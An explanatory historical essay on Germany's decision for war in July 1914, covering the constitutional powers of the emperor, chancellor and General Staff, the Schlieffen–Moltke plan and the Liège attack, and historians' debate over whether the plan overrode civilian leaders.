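# German war plans and civilian choices in July 1914

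## Who could decide on war in Germany in 1914

In the first days of August 1914 the German Empire declared war on Russia and then on France, and sent its army into Belgium. The crisis began on 28 June, when a Bosnian Serb, Gavrilo Princip, shot and killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, in the Bosnian capital Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally, decided to make war on Serbia over the murder. Russia moved to support Serbia, and Germany responded to the Russian mobilisation by attacking in the west, because its army's only current plan for a great war began with defeating France by way of Belgium. Historians call the five weeks from the murder to the general war the July Crisis.

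A century of research has produced no consensus on the origins of the war, according to *July Crisis 1914*, an article in the scholarly encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online. Historians disagree, among other things, about the part the German war plan played. Some hold that the officers who wrote it left the civilian leaders nothing to decide once Russia mobilised. Others reply that the civilians knew the plan in outline, had accepted it before the crisis, and chose to run the risk. Which view is correct depends first on who had the right to decide.

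### The emperor

Germany was a federation, mostly of monarchies, headed by the King of Prussia as German Emperor. Wilhelm II had held both titles since 1888. The constitution of 1871 gave him the power to declare war and conclude peace in the name of the Reich (GHDI, *Constitution of the German Empire (April 16, 1871)*). He commanded the whole army in war and peace, and every German soldier was bound by oath to obey him unconditionally. He appointed the chancellor, who headed the civilian government. He also chose the Prussian minister of war and the chief of the General Staff, the body of officers in Berlin that wrote the army's war plans. Mombauer notes in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War* that he did not have to consult anyone about these appointments.

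To declare war, the emperor needed the consent of the Federal Council (Bundesrat), where the governments of the member states voted, unless an enemy had already attacked German territory or the German coast. Prussia cast 17 of the council's original 58 votes, so he could not win a vote there with Prussian support alone. The chancellor also had to countersign the declaration. As Grawe (2020) points out in *Civilian and Military Power (Germany)*, the Reichstag, the elected parliament, had no vote on war. Its power over the army came from the budget. The deputies approved the war credits unanimously on 4 August 1914, and Grawe argues that a refusal would have ended the war before it began. That may be so, but Germany had already been at war with Russia for three days, and the deputies were voting on how to pay for a war that others had started.

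Much therefore depended on Wilhelm, who thought of himself as a soldier and wanted to lead the army in person. According to Mombauer, however, he lacked the skill and patience to do so, and spent his energy on parades and new uniforms. A comparison of the warring monarchies in 1914-1918-Online notes that he deferred to the professional soldiers on military decisions in the crisis of 1914, as did the Austrian emperor and the tsar.

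### The chancellor and the foreign secretary

Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg had been chancellor since 1909. The state secretaries, who headed the imperial departments, were his subordinates rather than his equals, as they would have been in a British cabinet. One of them, Gottlieb von Jagow, had run the Foreign Office since 1913. Jagow dealt with the foreign ambassadors in Berlin and sent orders to Germany's own ambassadors abroad. He could shape a crisis through what he told them and when, but he had no authority over soldiers.

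Bethmann remained chancellor for as long as the emperor wanted him. The Reichstag could not dismiss him, though he needed its goodwill to pass laws and budgets. His strongest power over a decision for war was to withhold his signature. The emperor could dismiss him the same day for doing so, but would then have had to find another chancellor willing to sign.

The chancellor had influence over the army's size, funding and equipment, which were matters of administration, but not the same influence over its orders and war plans, which were matters of command. This division explains why specialists seem to disagree about his power. Grawe calls the military the one area of state activity that the chancellor could hardly influence, while Stein (2021), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, finds that the chancellor had clear primacy in arming the army, with the War Ministry acting as his instrument.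 In the 1890s Germany had a population half as large again as France's but a smaller standing army, partly because the War Ministry heeded the chancellors' reluctance to pay for more men. Bethmann provided the impetus for the laws of 1912 and 1913 that enlarged the army, having changed his mind during a confrontation with France over Morocco in 1911.

### The War Ministry and the General Staff

Erich von Falkenhayn, Prussian minister of war since 1913, was responsible for the army's organisation, weapons, equipment and funds, and he defended its budget before the Reichstag. Legally he was only a Prussian minister, since Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg had their own war ministers, but in the Reichstag he spoke in effect for the whole army. He could see the emperor directly and press him to mobilise or to wait, but he could not command troops and did not write their war plan. He owed obedience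 to the emperor as a general and to the Prussian constitution as a minister, and if the two conflicted he could only resign. Mombauer finds that the office changed hands more often than any other influential military post.

Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, nephew of the Moltke who had won the wars of 1866 and 1870–71, had been chief of the General Staff since 1906. Stein considers the General Staff the weakest part of the military hierarchy in peacetime. The War Ministry decided the army's size and equipment. The emperor's Military Cabinet, a small personnel office that answered only to him, filled the senior posts. One of Moltke's former colleagues complained after the war that it had often ignored Moltke's suggestions, even for the generals who were to carry out his plan. The commanders of the army corps trained the troops and largely decided how they would fight. Moltke had the right to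 speak to the emperor in person, but so did the minister of war, the heads of the cabinets, every corps commander and many others, who all competed for his attention. Moltke's advantage over them was his friendship with Wilhelm. He had served for years as Wilhelm's adjutant and could see him alone, which his predecessor Alfred von Schlieffen apparently never could. Wilhelm had appointed him over the protests of the chief of the Military Cabinet, who threatened to resign.

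The General Staff was also weak in politics, and a chancellor could evidently refuse a general's request for war. Several of its chiefs urged a preventive war, meaning one started before the enemy grows stronger. Moltke the Elder, uncle of the younger Moltke, asked for one in 1875 and again in 1887, and Chancellor Otto von Bismarck turned him down. Schlieffen urged one in 1905 and soon lost his post, probably for that reason, according to Stein.

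The General Staff alone, however, wrote the plans for mobilisation, deployment and operations, which it revised every year. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, its proposals had gone to the king through the War Ministry. Moltke the Elder won the right to send orders straight to the armies in the field and kept his influence after his victories, and in time the chief of staff gained his own permanent access to the monarch. From then on, no other office had to approve a war plan before it took effect, and Germany had no council in which the army, the navy and the civilian government could have reviewed one together. In wartime, the chief of the General Staff would also direct operations and issue orders in the emperor's name, although in peacetime he could not decide the size of the army.

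### Why the plan lay outside the chancellor's authority

This arrangement rested legally on the emperor's personal power of command (*Kommandogewalt*). The chancellor or the minister of war had to countersign the emperor's decisions about the army's budget, supplies or size, and a minister who signed could expect questions in the Reichstag. Decisions about command needed no second signature. To keep the Reichstag away from command, the monarchy gradually moved such matters from the minister of war, who had to face the deputies, to officers who answered only to the emperor. A plan for moving the army and fighting with it counted as command, so no civilian had to sign it, and the chancellor had no legal right to amend or forbid it. He could ask about it, and the emperor and Moltke were free to tell him. Stein holds that the political leaders explicitly approved the planning and so submitted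 to the soldiers voluntarily, while Grawe stresses how much the General Staff kept from them. The law does not explain why Bethmann raised no objection to the parts of the plan he knew.

### Allies, enemies and two fronts

Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed the Triple Alliance. The Entente of France, Russia and Great Britain opposed them. France and Russia had a military alliance dating from 1892. Open University's *The July Crisis* explains that Britain had understandings with both but no treaty obliging it to fight for either. In late July both sides were trying to find out what the British would do. Serbia belonged to neither bloc, but Russia regarded itself as the protector of the Slav peoples, and the ministers in Vienna knew that an attack on Serbia could bring Russia in.

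Germany lay between France and Russia, which were allies, so a war with one would very likely mean a war with both. Moltke the Elder already thought a two-front war inevitable a few years after he had beaten France in 1871. An army divided equally between the frontiers risked being too weak on each, so the General Staff looked for a way to beat one enemy before the other was ready. Russia was vast and slow to assemble its troops, and a quick victory seemed possible only in France. The Schlieffen–Moltke plan, in force in 1914, therefore sent most of the army west first, through Belgium, although the great powers, including Prussia, had guaranteed Belgium's permanent neutrality in 1839.

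This solution was becoming less likely to work. From about 1910 German intelligence reported that the Russians were learning to mobilise faster, and the General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest Russia would be too strong for Germany to have much chance of winning. Germany had made its own position worse by building a battle fleet from 1898, which took money from the army and antagonised Britain. By 1905 the General Staff had begun to include Britain in its planning.

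### Mobilisation, deployment and the opening of hostilities

Much of the argument about July 1914 depends on the differences between mobilisation, deployment, the opening of hostilities and a declaration of war. Mobilisation means calling up the reservists and bringing the army to war strength. Deployment (*Aufmarsch*) is the movement of that army by rail to its starting positions on a chosen frontier. Hostilities open when troops cross a border or start shooting. A declaration of war is a legal act that need not coincide with any of the other steps. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, but the first country its troops entered in force, on 2 August, was Luxembourg, with which it was not at war.

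An army can mobilise, and even deploy, without fighting. The Russian government insisted that its early measures did not make war unavoidable, and 1914-1918-Online accepts this but calls them a first step down a slippery slope. The French held their troops ten kilometres behind the frontier so that no accidental clash could make France look like the aggressor. The German plan left much less time between mobilising and fighting. Moltke had included a surprise attack on Liège, a Belgian fortress on the way west, and troops had to set out for it within days of the order to mobilise, before most of the army had reached the frontier.

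Germany also had an official stage just short of mobilisation, the "state of imminent danger of war" (*Kriegsgefahrzustand*), which Wilhelm proclaimed on 31 July. Grawe writes that Wilhelm declared a "state of war" that day, but this refers to domestic law, as Germany was not yet at war with any other country. Under the Prussian Law of Siege of 1851, regional army commanders took over executive power and authority over local civil officials.

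### The July Crisis by date

The 1914-1918-Online article dates most of the steps between the Sarajevo assassination and the British declaration of war. The Open University and *July Crisis*, from the open textbook library LibreTexts, fill in the last days. The Open University groups the invasion of Belgium with Germany's declaration of war on France on 3 August, but German troops crossed the Belgian border on the morning of 4 August.

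| Date (1914) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 June | Gavrilo Princip kills Archduke Franz Ferdinand and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo. |
| 5 July | Count Hoyos, an Austro-Hungarian envoy, arrives in Berlin; Wilhelm II promises Germany's full support (the "blank cheque"). |
| 7 July | The joint council of ministers in Vienna discusses war with Serbia and favours an ultimatum. |
| 14 July | Ministers in Vienna agree on the terms and timing of the ultimatum. |
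| 16–29 July | The French president and prime minister are away from France on a state visit to Russia. |
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary delivers the ultimatum in Belgrade, with 48 hours to reply. |
| 24 July | The Russian council of ministers discusses the ultimatum. |
| 25 July | Serbia accepts almost all the demands; Austria-Hungary breaks off diplomatic relations. |
| 26 July | Russia begins its "period preparatory to war". |
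| 26 July | Britain proposes a conference to mediate. |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. |
| 28 July | Wilhelm II proposes that Austria-Hungary halt in Belgrade. |
| 29–30 July | Bethmann Hollweg urges restraint on Austria-Hungary. |
| 30 July | Tsar Nicholas II authorises general mobilisation for the next day. |
| 31 July | Germany proclaims the state of imminent danger of war. |
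| 31 July | Germany sends ultimatums to Russia and France. |
| 1 August | France and Germany order general mobilisation. |
| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia. |
| 2 August | German troops invade Luxembourg. |
| 2 August | Germany presents an ultimatum to Belgium. |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France. |
| 3 August | Italy announces its neutrality. |
| 4 August | German troops invade Belgium. |
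| 4 August | The Reichstag approves the war credits. |
| 4 August | Britain declares war on Germany. |

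## How the Schlieffen–Moltke plan worked

The Schlieffen–Moltke plan divided a two-front war into a quick campaign against France and then one against Russia, with the victorious troops moving east by rail. Historians have had to piece the plan together from surviving copies and summaries, because the General Staff burned each year's deployment plan when the next came into force, and a British air raid in April 1945 destroyed most of the army archive in Potsdam. *The Schlieffen Plan* (Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, 2014) prints the deployment plans for 1893 to 1914 from these sources, along with essays by several historians.

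### Why France came first

Moltke the Elder and Alfred von Waldersee, who ran the General Staff until 1891, had planned to hold off the French from behind the German fortresses with part of the army while the rest made limited attacks on Russia alongside the Austrians. Schlieffen, who succeeded Waldersee, believed that Germany would lose a long war. In 1901 he told his officers that Germany's position between its enemies helped only if it struck one with full force while holding off the other, then used the railways to gain superior numbers on the second front.

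Schlieffen planned to strike France first because the French mobilised quickly and, unlike the Russians, had little room to retreat. Moltke repeated the argument in a memorandum of December 1911. He wrote that France had no large reserves of men and could hardly carry on after losing the first great battles, whereas Russia could withdraw into its interior after a defeat and drag out the war indefinitely.

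An attack on France, however, would have to get past the chain of fortresses that the French had built along the common frontier after their defeat in 1871. Schlieffen pressed for heavier guns and for some years planned to break through near Nancy. In 1905 the French parliament voted another 193 million francs to modernise the fortresses, and a year later Moltke reported that their armour would easily withstand the heaviest German artillery. The army could not go round them on French soil either, because the space between the Vosges mountains and the Belgian and Luxembourg borders was too narrow. Schlieffen had concluded in August 1897 that an army attacking around Verdun, near the northern end of the fortress line, should not hesitate to enter Luxembourg and Belgium.

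Schlieffen at first considered only a short hook around Verdun. Gerhard Gross shows in his chapter of the 2014 volume how the plan grew. In 1904 German intelligence reported that the French were extending their left wing northwards and that, with their Russian ally at war with Japan, they would probably wait behind their forts. A short hook might not have dislodged them. In the deployment plan for 1905–06 Schlieffen placed five armies with seventeen corps between Diedenhofen (now Thionville) and the Dutch border, where the previous year's plan had put two armies with eight corps. He also intended, for the first time, to cross the Netherlands.

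### The Schlieffen memorandum and its missing divisions

Schlieffen left office at the turn of 1905–06 and gave his successor a text on war against France, known as the Schlieffen memorandum. In it, a strong right wing marches through the southern Netherlands and Belgium into northern France, passes the end of the fortress line and attacks the French army in the flank and rear. According to Stein, Schlieffen expected to destroy that army southwest of Paris about forty days after mobilisation, in time to send the troops east. The historian Terence Holmes reads the memorandum as a set of responses to different French moves, with the French army as the target wherever it stood, though popular accounts often reduce it to a march around Paris. Gross goes further and thinks Schlieffen regarded the march west of Paris as the worst case, because he had too few men for it.

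Schlieffen had tried out the idea in 1905 on a staff ride, an exercise in which officers played opposing commanders in an imaginary campaign. He led the Germans himself. In one run the French retreated and he went round Paris to the west, crossing the Seine near Rouen on the thirty-fourth day of mobilisation. In another he passed east of Paris and had pushed the French towards the Swiss border by the fifty-sixth day, more than two weeks beyond the planned forty. A Colonel Matthiass proposed a different French defence, with a thinner centre and a stronger left wing stretching as far as Lille. Schlieffen did not play it, officially because it did not suit the French national character, but Gross suspects he left it out because it was the most dangerous to him. Halstead, in *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars*, a study of war games before 1914, counts this exercise among the rare German ones that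 tested an actual war plan. If it was such a test, leaving out Matthiass's defence made it easier than it should have been.

Schlieffen also counted on troops that Germany did not have. The main deployment plan for 1905–06 sent the entire army west: 26 active corps of two divisions each and 20 reserve divisions, or 72 divisions in all. Terence Zuber, a former American officer who later challenged the whole story of the plan, calculated that the memorandum required 24 more, for a total of about 96. Hermann von Kuhl, a General Staff officer under Schlieffen, wrote in 1920 that the march through Belgium would have needed eight new corps of replacement troops.

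The army may have been able to raise the missing units. Holmes points out that it had sent barely trained replacement troops into the field in 1866 and 1870–71, and that some districts had spare battalions and batteries around which new units could form. Robert Foley, another contributor to Ehlert and colleagues, adds that the War Ministry created four new corps within six weeks during the First World War. Schlieffen's officers were less confident. When they objected to his use of 36 reserve divisions in a 1904 exercise, he reduced the number to 23 for the next one, which was still more than the 20 in that year's deployment plan. In the 1890s he had planned the attack on Nancy around heavy guns that the army did not own. Because he often planned with forces that did not exist, their inclusion in the memorandum is weaker evidence that it was not serious, although the army could not have carried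 it out in full in 1906.

### What Moltke changed

Moltke kept the order of the two campaigns and the march through Belgium. Schlieffen had written the memorandum when defeat by Japan and a revolution had crippled Russia, and Foley argues that he expected to face France alone. But by 1909 Moltke was planning against a recovering Russia, and unlike Schlieffen, he was unwilling to give up East Prussia. He assigned the Eighth Army to the east, with orders to protect the province and support an Austrian offensive.

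Moltke also expected the French to attack in Lorraine instead of waiting behind their forts. From 1908–09 he strengthened the German left wing, and by 1913–14 two armies with eight corps stood in the south. The five armies of the right wing had 26 corps, nine of them reserve corps, so the right was still more than three times as strong as the left. After the war his critics accused him of ruining Schlieffen's plan by weakening the right. Stein's account does not quite fit that charge, since the left wing was reinforced with eight newly formed divisions.

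The change with the largest political effect was Moltke's decision to keep the Netherlands neutral as an outlet for German trade in case of a blockade. From 1908–09 he no longer planned to march through the country, so the First and Second Armies, some 600,000 men with their horses, guns and supplies, had to enter Belgium through a gap only a few kilometres wide between Aachen and the southern edge of the Dutch province of Limburg.

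Beyond the gap lay Liège, a railway junction on the river Meuse with a ring of forts around it. Schlieffen would have gone past it on the Dutch side, but Moltke's armies could not. As long as the forts held out, they could block the roads and the railway, and a regular siege would have taken too long for the forty-day schedule. The Belgians could also destroy the railway lines on which the German advance would depend. Moltke therefore decided to seize the city by surprise, before the defenders were ready, with brigades that would march without waiting for their reservists. The attack entered the plans for 1909–10, and Moltke explained his reasoning in a letter of July 1915.

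Moltke's plan to respect Dutch neutrality depended on capturing Liège quickly. The deployment orders for 1913–14 instructed the First Army to cross Dutch territory if the city had not fallen by the twelfth day of mobilisation.

### From the mobilisation order to the fortieth day

The General Staff counted time in mobilisation days. Wilhelm signed the mobilisation order on 1 August 1914 and day 1 was 2 August, so day 12 was 13 August and day 40 was 10 September. The table compares the events of that month with the planned dates and shows whether each step was an act of war.

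| Date (1914) | Mobilisation day | Step | Act of war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August | Order | Wilhelm orders mobilisation; Germany declares war on Russia | Mobilising is not one; the declaration opens the war with Russia |
| 2 August | 1 | Reservists begin to report; troops occupy Luxembourg; Germany demands passage through Belgium | Yes: invasion of a neutral state with no declaration of war |
| 3 August | 2 | Germany declares war on France | Yes, in law |
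| 4 August | 3 | Troops cross the Belgian border towards Liège | Yes: invasion of a second neutral state |
| 5–7 August | 4–6 | The brigades attack at night and enter the city; the forts hold out | Open fighting with Belgium |
| 13 August | 12 | Planned deadline for Liège | A failure would have meant invading the Netherlands |
| 16 August | 15 | The last forts fall | Fighting continues |
| 18 August | 17 | The right wing begins its main advance | Fighting continues |
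| 10 September | 40 | Approximate planned date for victory over France and the move east | The Germans are in fact retreating from the river Marne |

The mobilization order of 1 August legally applied only to Germans, but it led to the invasion of Luxembourg on 2 August and of Belgium on 4 August, about two weeks before the main armies were ready to advance.

Schlieffen's version also called for quick action. In 1905–06 he had ordered five cavalry divisions to capture the bridges over the Meuse and secure the railway lines running west from Germany. The cavalry could probably have waited a few days for diplomacy, but a surprise attack on a fortress became harder with each day the garrison had to prepare. Mombauer writes in her chapter of the volume that the Liège attack had to come as early as possible, preferably before any declaration of war.

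### How a quarrel with Russia led to an attack on France

Germany mobilised in 1914 because Russia had done so. The General Staff assumed that France would fight as Russia's ally and that the army could beat only one of them at a time. Because the army could not beat Russia quickly, it had to attack France first. It could not break the French fortresses in time, so it had to go through Belgium. The plan ruled out Dutch roads, so the army needed Liège, which it could take quickly only by surprise. German soldiers therefore had to cross a neutral border within three days of mobilisation, although neither Belgium nor France had any part in the original quarrel. Wilhelm had grasped the main point during the Balkan crisis of 1908–09, when he remarked that "in order to march against Moscow Paris must first be taken".

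Some steps in this reasoning were more certain than others. The fortresses and the size of Russia were facts, and the Russian timetable could be estimated. The early attack on Liège followed from Moltke's own decision to spare the Netherlands. The expectation that France would fight was a political judgement. It was reasonable, because France and Russia had agreed to march into Germany on the fifteenth day of mobilisation, but Moltke thought Germany could not wait to confirm it. In a note on 1 August 1914, he recalled telling the Foreign Office years earlier that if Russia declared war and France's attitude was in doubt, Germany would have to declare war on France at once. An undecided France was as much a problem for his plan as a hostile one, because each day of waiting left less time before the Russians arrived in strength.

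Moltke defended the Belgian route in the same terms after the invasion had begun. The Bavarian envoy in Berlin reported him as saying on 5 August that an attack from German territory alone would have taken three months, too long to leave any hope of also defeating Russia. This was Moltke's own estimate, and he had good reason to make the alternative look bad. Military historians have since doubted the Belgian route too, because the roads and railways of Belgium and northern France could hardly have moved enough troops far enough to catch a retreating French army.

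The plan had some flexibility, but it came too late to help Belgium. Moltke said that marching through Belgium was only a means to an end. If the main French army left its fortifications to attack in Lorraine, he was prepared to give up the envelopment and fight it there. But such an attack could hardly develop before the second week of mobilisation, and the Germans had to be in Liège by then. Stein describes a plan that fixed each day's destination in advance, while Gross finds that Schlieffen left the place of the decisive battle open. The difference matters little for July 1914, because the opening moves were the rigid part.

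By July 1914 Germany had no other deployment ready. The General Staff had stopped updating the Great Eastern Deployment in April 1913, and its orders for 1913–14 directed preparations primarily against France. The orders allowed for Russia staying out of a war, in which case the Eighth Army might also go west, but made no provision for France staying out. These limits applied only once Germany had mobilised, and the plan did not determine whether or when the emperor signed the mobilisation order.

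### Did the Schlieffen plan exist?

In 1999 Zuber claimed that "there never was a Schlieffen plan". He argued in an article that year, and then in a book, *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan*, that General Staff officers had made up the story after the war. It let them blame their defeat on the Marne in September 1914 on the dead Moltke, who had supposedly spoiled an infallible plan left by the dead Schlieffen. On Zuber's reading, Schlieffen never intended a deep invasion of France. He wanted to let the French and Russians attack and then defeat them near the frontier with counterattacks, as he did in many of his exercises. Zuber took Schlieffen's memorandum to be an argument for a larger army, since it used divisions that did not exist and his daughters kept it among family photographs instead of it being in a General Staff safe. He concluded that a main piece of evidence for German war guilt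 had disappeared. Zuber's chapter appears in the German edition of the volume, published in 2006, but he refused permission to include it in the English one.

Holmes replied first, arguing that the memorandum did not, as Zuber claimed, prescribe a march on Paris regardless of what the French did. Foley argued that Schlieffen used the exercises mainly to train officers, so a defensive battle in one of them reveals little about the actual war plan. Reports of staff rides went to all twenty-five army corps and carried a lower secrecy grade than war plans, and Schlieffen often altered the course of an exercise to make a point. Halstead accepts Foley's interpretation as the better reading of the evidence.

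Foley and Gross set aside most of the exercises, yet Gross relies on the 1905 staff ride, in which German troops reached the Seine. Foley notes that former General Staff officers described this ride as a test of the new plan, but their accounts come from memoirs written after the war, the kind of testimony that Zuber distrusts. The deployment plans are better evidence because they were working orders. In the plan for 1906–07, the last for which Schlieffen was responsible, the whole army except the Seventh Army was to wheel left through Belgium, with the Eighth Army covering the flank near Metz. That is hard to read as preparation for a counterattack at the frontier. Gross also traced the original memorandum. Moltke wrote notes in its margins and kept it at the General Staff, and it was later stored in an iron cabinet belonging to the president of the national archive. The family's papers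 were drafts and copies.

Zuber's critics concede part of his case. Gross agrees that the memorandum was not a detailed operational plan for a two-front war, and the research that Zuber provoked has shown that Schlieffen was more flexible than older textbooks suggest. Halstead thinks the debate has settled on a compromise, in which Schlieffen meant the long march through the Low Countries only for a war with France alone, planned counterattacks for a two-front war, and would not have used the memorandum as Moltke did. This may be too simple, because Foley found two deployment plans for 1905–06 that both sent the western armies through Belgium and the Netherlands, although the second kept back three corps and four reserve divisions, presumably for the east. Gross sees more continuity, with Moltke following Schlieffen's principles for a two-front war but changing the operations.

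How the plan worked in 1914 does not depend on what Schlieffen intended. Mombauer prefers to speak of a Moltke plan, for which the evidence is much fuller. Zuber argued that the Germans planned the attack on Liège because Lord Haldane, a British minister, warned them in 1912 that Britain would intervene, which made Belgium a likely enemy. Mombauer replies that the plan already existed in 1910. Zuber also stressed, correctly, that the Germans stood on the defensive in Lorraine and East Prussia and that the French had an offensive plan of their own. But the Germans held back in those two regions to free troops for the attack through Belgium, and the French commander, Joseph Joffre, held his army back until he knew what the Germans were doing. Moltke wrote in December 1912 that an offensive against France would require violating Belgian neutrality, and he did not present the march through Belgium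 as a reply to anything the French might do.

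## The case that the war plan overrode the politicians

Gerhard Ritter, a conservative historian at the University of Freiburg, gave this argument its classic form. He found Schlieffen's papers in the United States in 1953 and published the memorandum of 1905–06 with a long commentary in *Der Schlieffenplan* (1956). Until then the German official histories had printed only fragments of it, and according to *Schlieffen Plan*, a later scholarly chapter, earlier discussions all contain serious misconceptions. Ritter subtitled his book "critique of a myth", the myth being that the plan would have guaranteed victory if Moltke had not spoiled it. He thought the plan had been a gamble from the start, and politically ruinous because invading Belgium was likely to bring Britain into the war.

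### Ritter on statecraft and the soldier's trade

Ritter set the plan in a longer history in *Staatskunst und Kriegshandwerk*, published in four volumes from 1954 and translated as *The Sword and the Scepter*. The German title contrasts statecraft with the soldier's trade. A soldier's training teaches him to defeat an enemy, while a statesman has to consider neutrals, allies, the peace that will follow and the future enemies a victory might create. Ritter accepted that a state needs both, provided the statesman has the last word.

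Ritter defined a state as militarist if technical military considerations decide political questions one-sidedly, or if a warlike outlook dominates its politics. Under this definition, a state can have a large army, or fight a war that a statesman starts and ends for political reasons, without being militarist. Ritter admired Bismarck, who fought three wars but refused Moltke the Elder's requests for a fourth, for keeping his generals under political control.

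Ritter argued that under Wilhelm II the generals' technical judgements came to dominate. Military History Online's *The Schlieffen Plan and a Two-Front War* sums up his portrait of Schlieffen as a "pure military technician" with no interest in politics, a portrait that Gerhard Gross disputes. On Ritter's view, Schlieffen could work out how many corps would fit on the Belgian roads without asking how the invasion would affect Germany's position in Europe. Bethmann inherited his plan. Ritter saw Bethmann as a conscientious official who wanted to avoid a general war but had neither the training nor the standing to question his generals. When Russia mobilised, Moltke told him that Germany had to attack in the west at once or lose the war. Ritter knew of no more tragic example of a government helplessly dependent on its strategists, and he called his volume on Bethmann's wartime chancellorship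 "the tragedy of statecraft".

A reviewer in The Spectator (1958) accepted much of this. He wrote that soldiers in Britain and Germany had thought along similar lines, but that "the strategists won" in Germany, where the politicians were weak and believed that military considerations came first in British and French diplomacy. He did not clear the diplomats, however. He thought the Germans invaded Belgium because they were already convinced that Britain would not stay neutral, and that judgement belonged to the Foreign Office. The historian Ludwig Dehio objected in the 1950s that Ritter had defined militarism too narrowly, as a quarrel between generals and ministers, when the trouble ran through German politics as a whole. This matters for 1914 because, if the chancellor shared his generals' outlook, it is harder to argue that they overruled him.

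Critics have also ascribed a motive to Ritter, since arguing that a few General Staff officers made the war unavoidable largely spares the chancellor, the diplomats and the educated class that served them from blame. Ritter belonged to that class. He had fought in the First World War, the Gestapo arrested him in 1944 for his links to the conservative opposition to Hitler, and in the 1960s he led the attack on Fritz Fischer, who held that Germany's civilian leaders had wanted the war. The critics may well be right about his sympathies, but that would not make his argument false. Whether Bethmann knew about the march through Belgium has to be settled from the files of the Foreign Office and the General Staff. The suspicion is still a good reason to check which documents Ritter left out.

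### Taylor's timetables

The English historian A. J. P. Taylor also blamed the plan, though he had written a hostile history of Germany in 1945 and had no wish to protect its chancellors. *War by Timetable* (1969) argued that no government had set out to start a great war in 1914. The general staffs of the continental powers had arranged to mobilise millions of men by rail, with every train scheduled in advance. Statesmen who knew little of these arrangements treated mobilisation as a threat they could make and withdraw while bargaining. In most countries this was nearly true, but German mobilisation led directly to an invasion. Taylor therefore concluded that a Russian gesture in support of Serbia was enough to start a war in the west, and that the Schlieffen plan was in the end the war's only cause.

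Ritter blamed a German problem, the failure of statesmen to control soldiers. Taylor thought that all the governments had trusted their military preparations to deter the others, and that Germany's were merely the most dangerous. His version is simpler but easier to attack, because a railway timetable fixes how long a movement takes once it has begun, but an emperor or a tsar still has to order it. Taylor's argument also requires that the orders came almost automatically, which a timetable cannot prove.

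### The cult of the offensive

In the summer 1984 issue of *International Security*, two American political scientists tried to explain why general staffs wrote such plans. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, argues that Europeans had come to believe in attack almost as a matter of faith. Rapid-firing rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had all helped defenders, as several recent wars had shown, but officers found reasons to believe the opposite. Ferdinand Foch, later a marshal of France, calculated that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the surplus is 10,000, so he concluded that better guns favour the attack. His calculation ignores the protection defenders get from lying in a trench while the attackers walk towards them.

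Van Evera traces the dangers of July 1914 to this belief. Where attack is easy, a small advantage in numbers is enough to conquer territory, so governments have more to gain by mobilising first and more to fear from a rival whose army is growing. They also hide their plans more carefully and try to present their opponents with faits accomplis. A general who holds this belief has good reason to attack France before Russia is ready, and Van Evera calls Schlieffen's plan a sensible response to an imaginary world. He argues that Germany could in fact have stood on the defensive in the west and fought a limited campaign against Russia.

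Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, traces the preference for attack to the interests of armies as organisations. Officers learn to expect war, so they would rather strike before an enemy grows stronger. An attacking army can follow its own plan, whereas a defender must improvise in response. An offensive also leaves less for diplomats to do, and the promise of a quick and easy victory makes an army popular and helps it get funding. In his book of the same year, *The Ideology of the Offensive*, Snyder argues that these preferences push armies towards attack even when the motive is self-defence.

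His evidence for Germany is that the General Staff knew the plan's weaknesses and stopped discussing them. Schlieffen's war games had indicated that the French could defeat the invasion by shifting troops by rail, as Joffre did in 1914. Earlier versions of the plan recorded worries about supplies, too few troops and an early Russian attack, and later versions omitted these worries although the planners had not resolved them. After 1891 the General Staff also stopped considering Moltke the Elder's idea of dividing the army between the two fronts, although Germany adopted something like it in 1915.

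Snyder also finds offensive plans in France and Russia, where soldiers and civilians had fallen out for different reasons. French republican governments distrusted the army after the Dreyfus Affair, in which it had wrongly convicted a Jewish officer of treason, and cut military service to two years. Officers who wanted longer service argued that only a well-trained army could attack, and after 1911 Joffre based French planning on that claim. In Russia, one group of generals wanted to attack Germany and another Austria-Hungary. No civilian had the authority to choose, so the army planned both offensives with too few men for either. These cases make it harder to attribute the German plan to one obsessive officer. They also weaken any simple link between civilian control and caution, since French ministers had more power over their army than Bethmann had over Germany's, yet the French plan was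 still offensive.

Military historians have objected to the word "cult". *The 'Cult of the Offensive' Revisited* (2002) finds a compelling military rationale for the renewed emphasis on attack, particularly after the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. It argues that officers wanted men resolute enough to use the new weapons, and did not expect courage alone to defeat firepower. Stein, who keeps the term, points out that the Japanese had attacked modern defences and won despite terrible losses, and that the German army responded by greatly expanding its heavy artillery. If so, the belief was a mistaken or at least risky reading of real evidence. That would weaken the psychological part of Van Evera's explanation but leave most of the rest intact, because a reasoned belief in attack creates the same pressure to move first.

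The larger difficulty is that civilians also shared in the cult of the offensive. Bethmann himself expected a war to be a "brief storm". Van Evera counts this in favor of his theory, which he says holds whether or not Fischer was right about German aims. But it weakens Ritter's case, because soldiers did not need to override politicians who already agreed with them.

### The argument in four claims

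Put together, the case runs as follows:

1. The General Staff kept the plan secret from the civilian leaders, or they were in no position to challenge it.
2. Germany had no other plan for a war with Russia.
3. The plan could succeed only if the army moved quickly, so each day of waiting made defeat more likely.
4. Once Russia mobilised, therefore, the diplomats ran out of time.

None of these writers defends all four claims in this form. Each is open to a different kind of evidence.

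### Secrecy and deference

The broad claim that the war plan was kept secret from civilian leaders fails if a chancellor or foreign secretary knew of the march through Belgium before 1914, and Snyder accepts that they did. Bernhard von Bülow, chancellor from 1900 to 1909, gave way to Schlieffen as soon as he discovered the plan, and Jagow stopped discussing the matter after receiving a memorandum from Moltke. The claim holds up better for the surprise attack on Liège, which Van Evera believes the planners concealed from Bethmann, the navy secretary Alfred von Tirpitz and possibly Wilhelm. A chancellor who knew about Belgium but not Liège could have expected about two weeks between the mobilisation order and the invasion, instead of three days.

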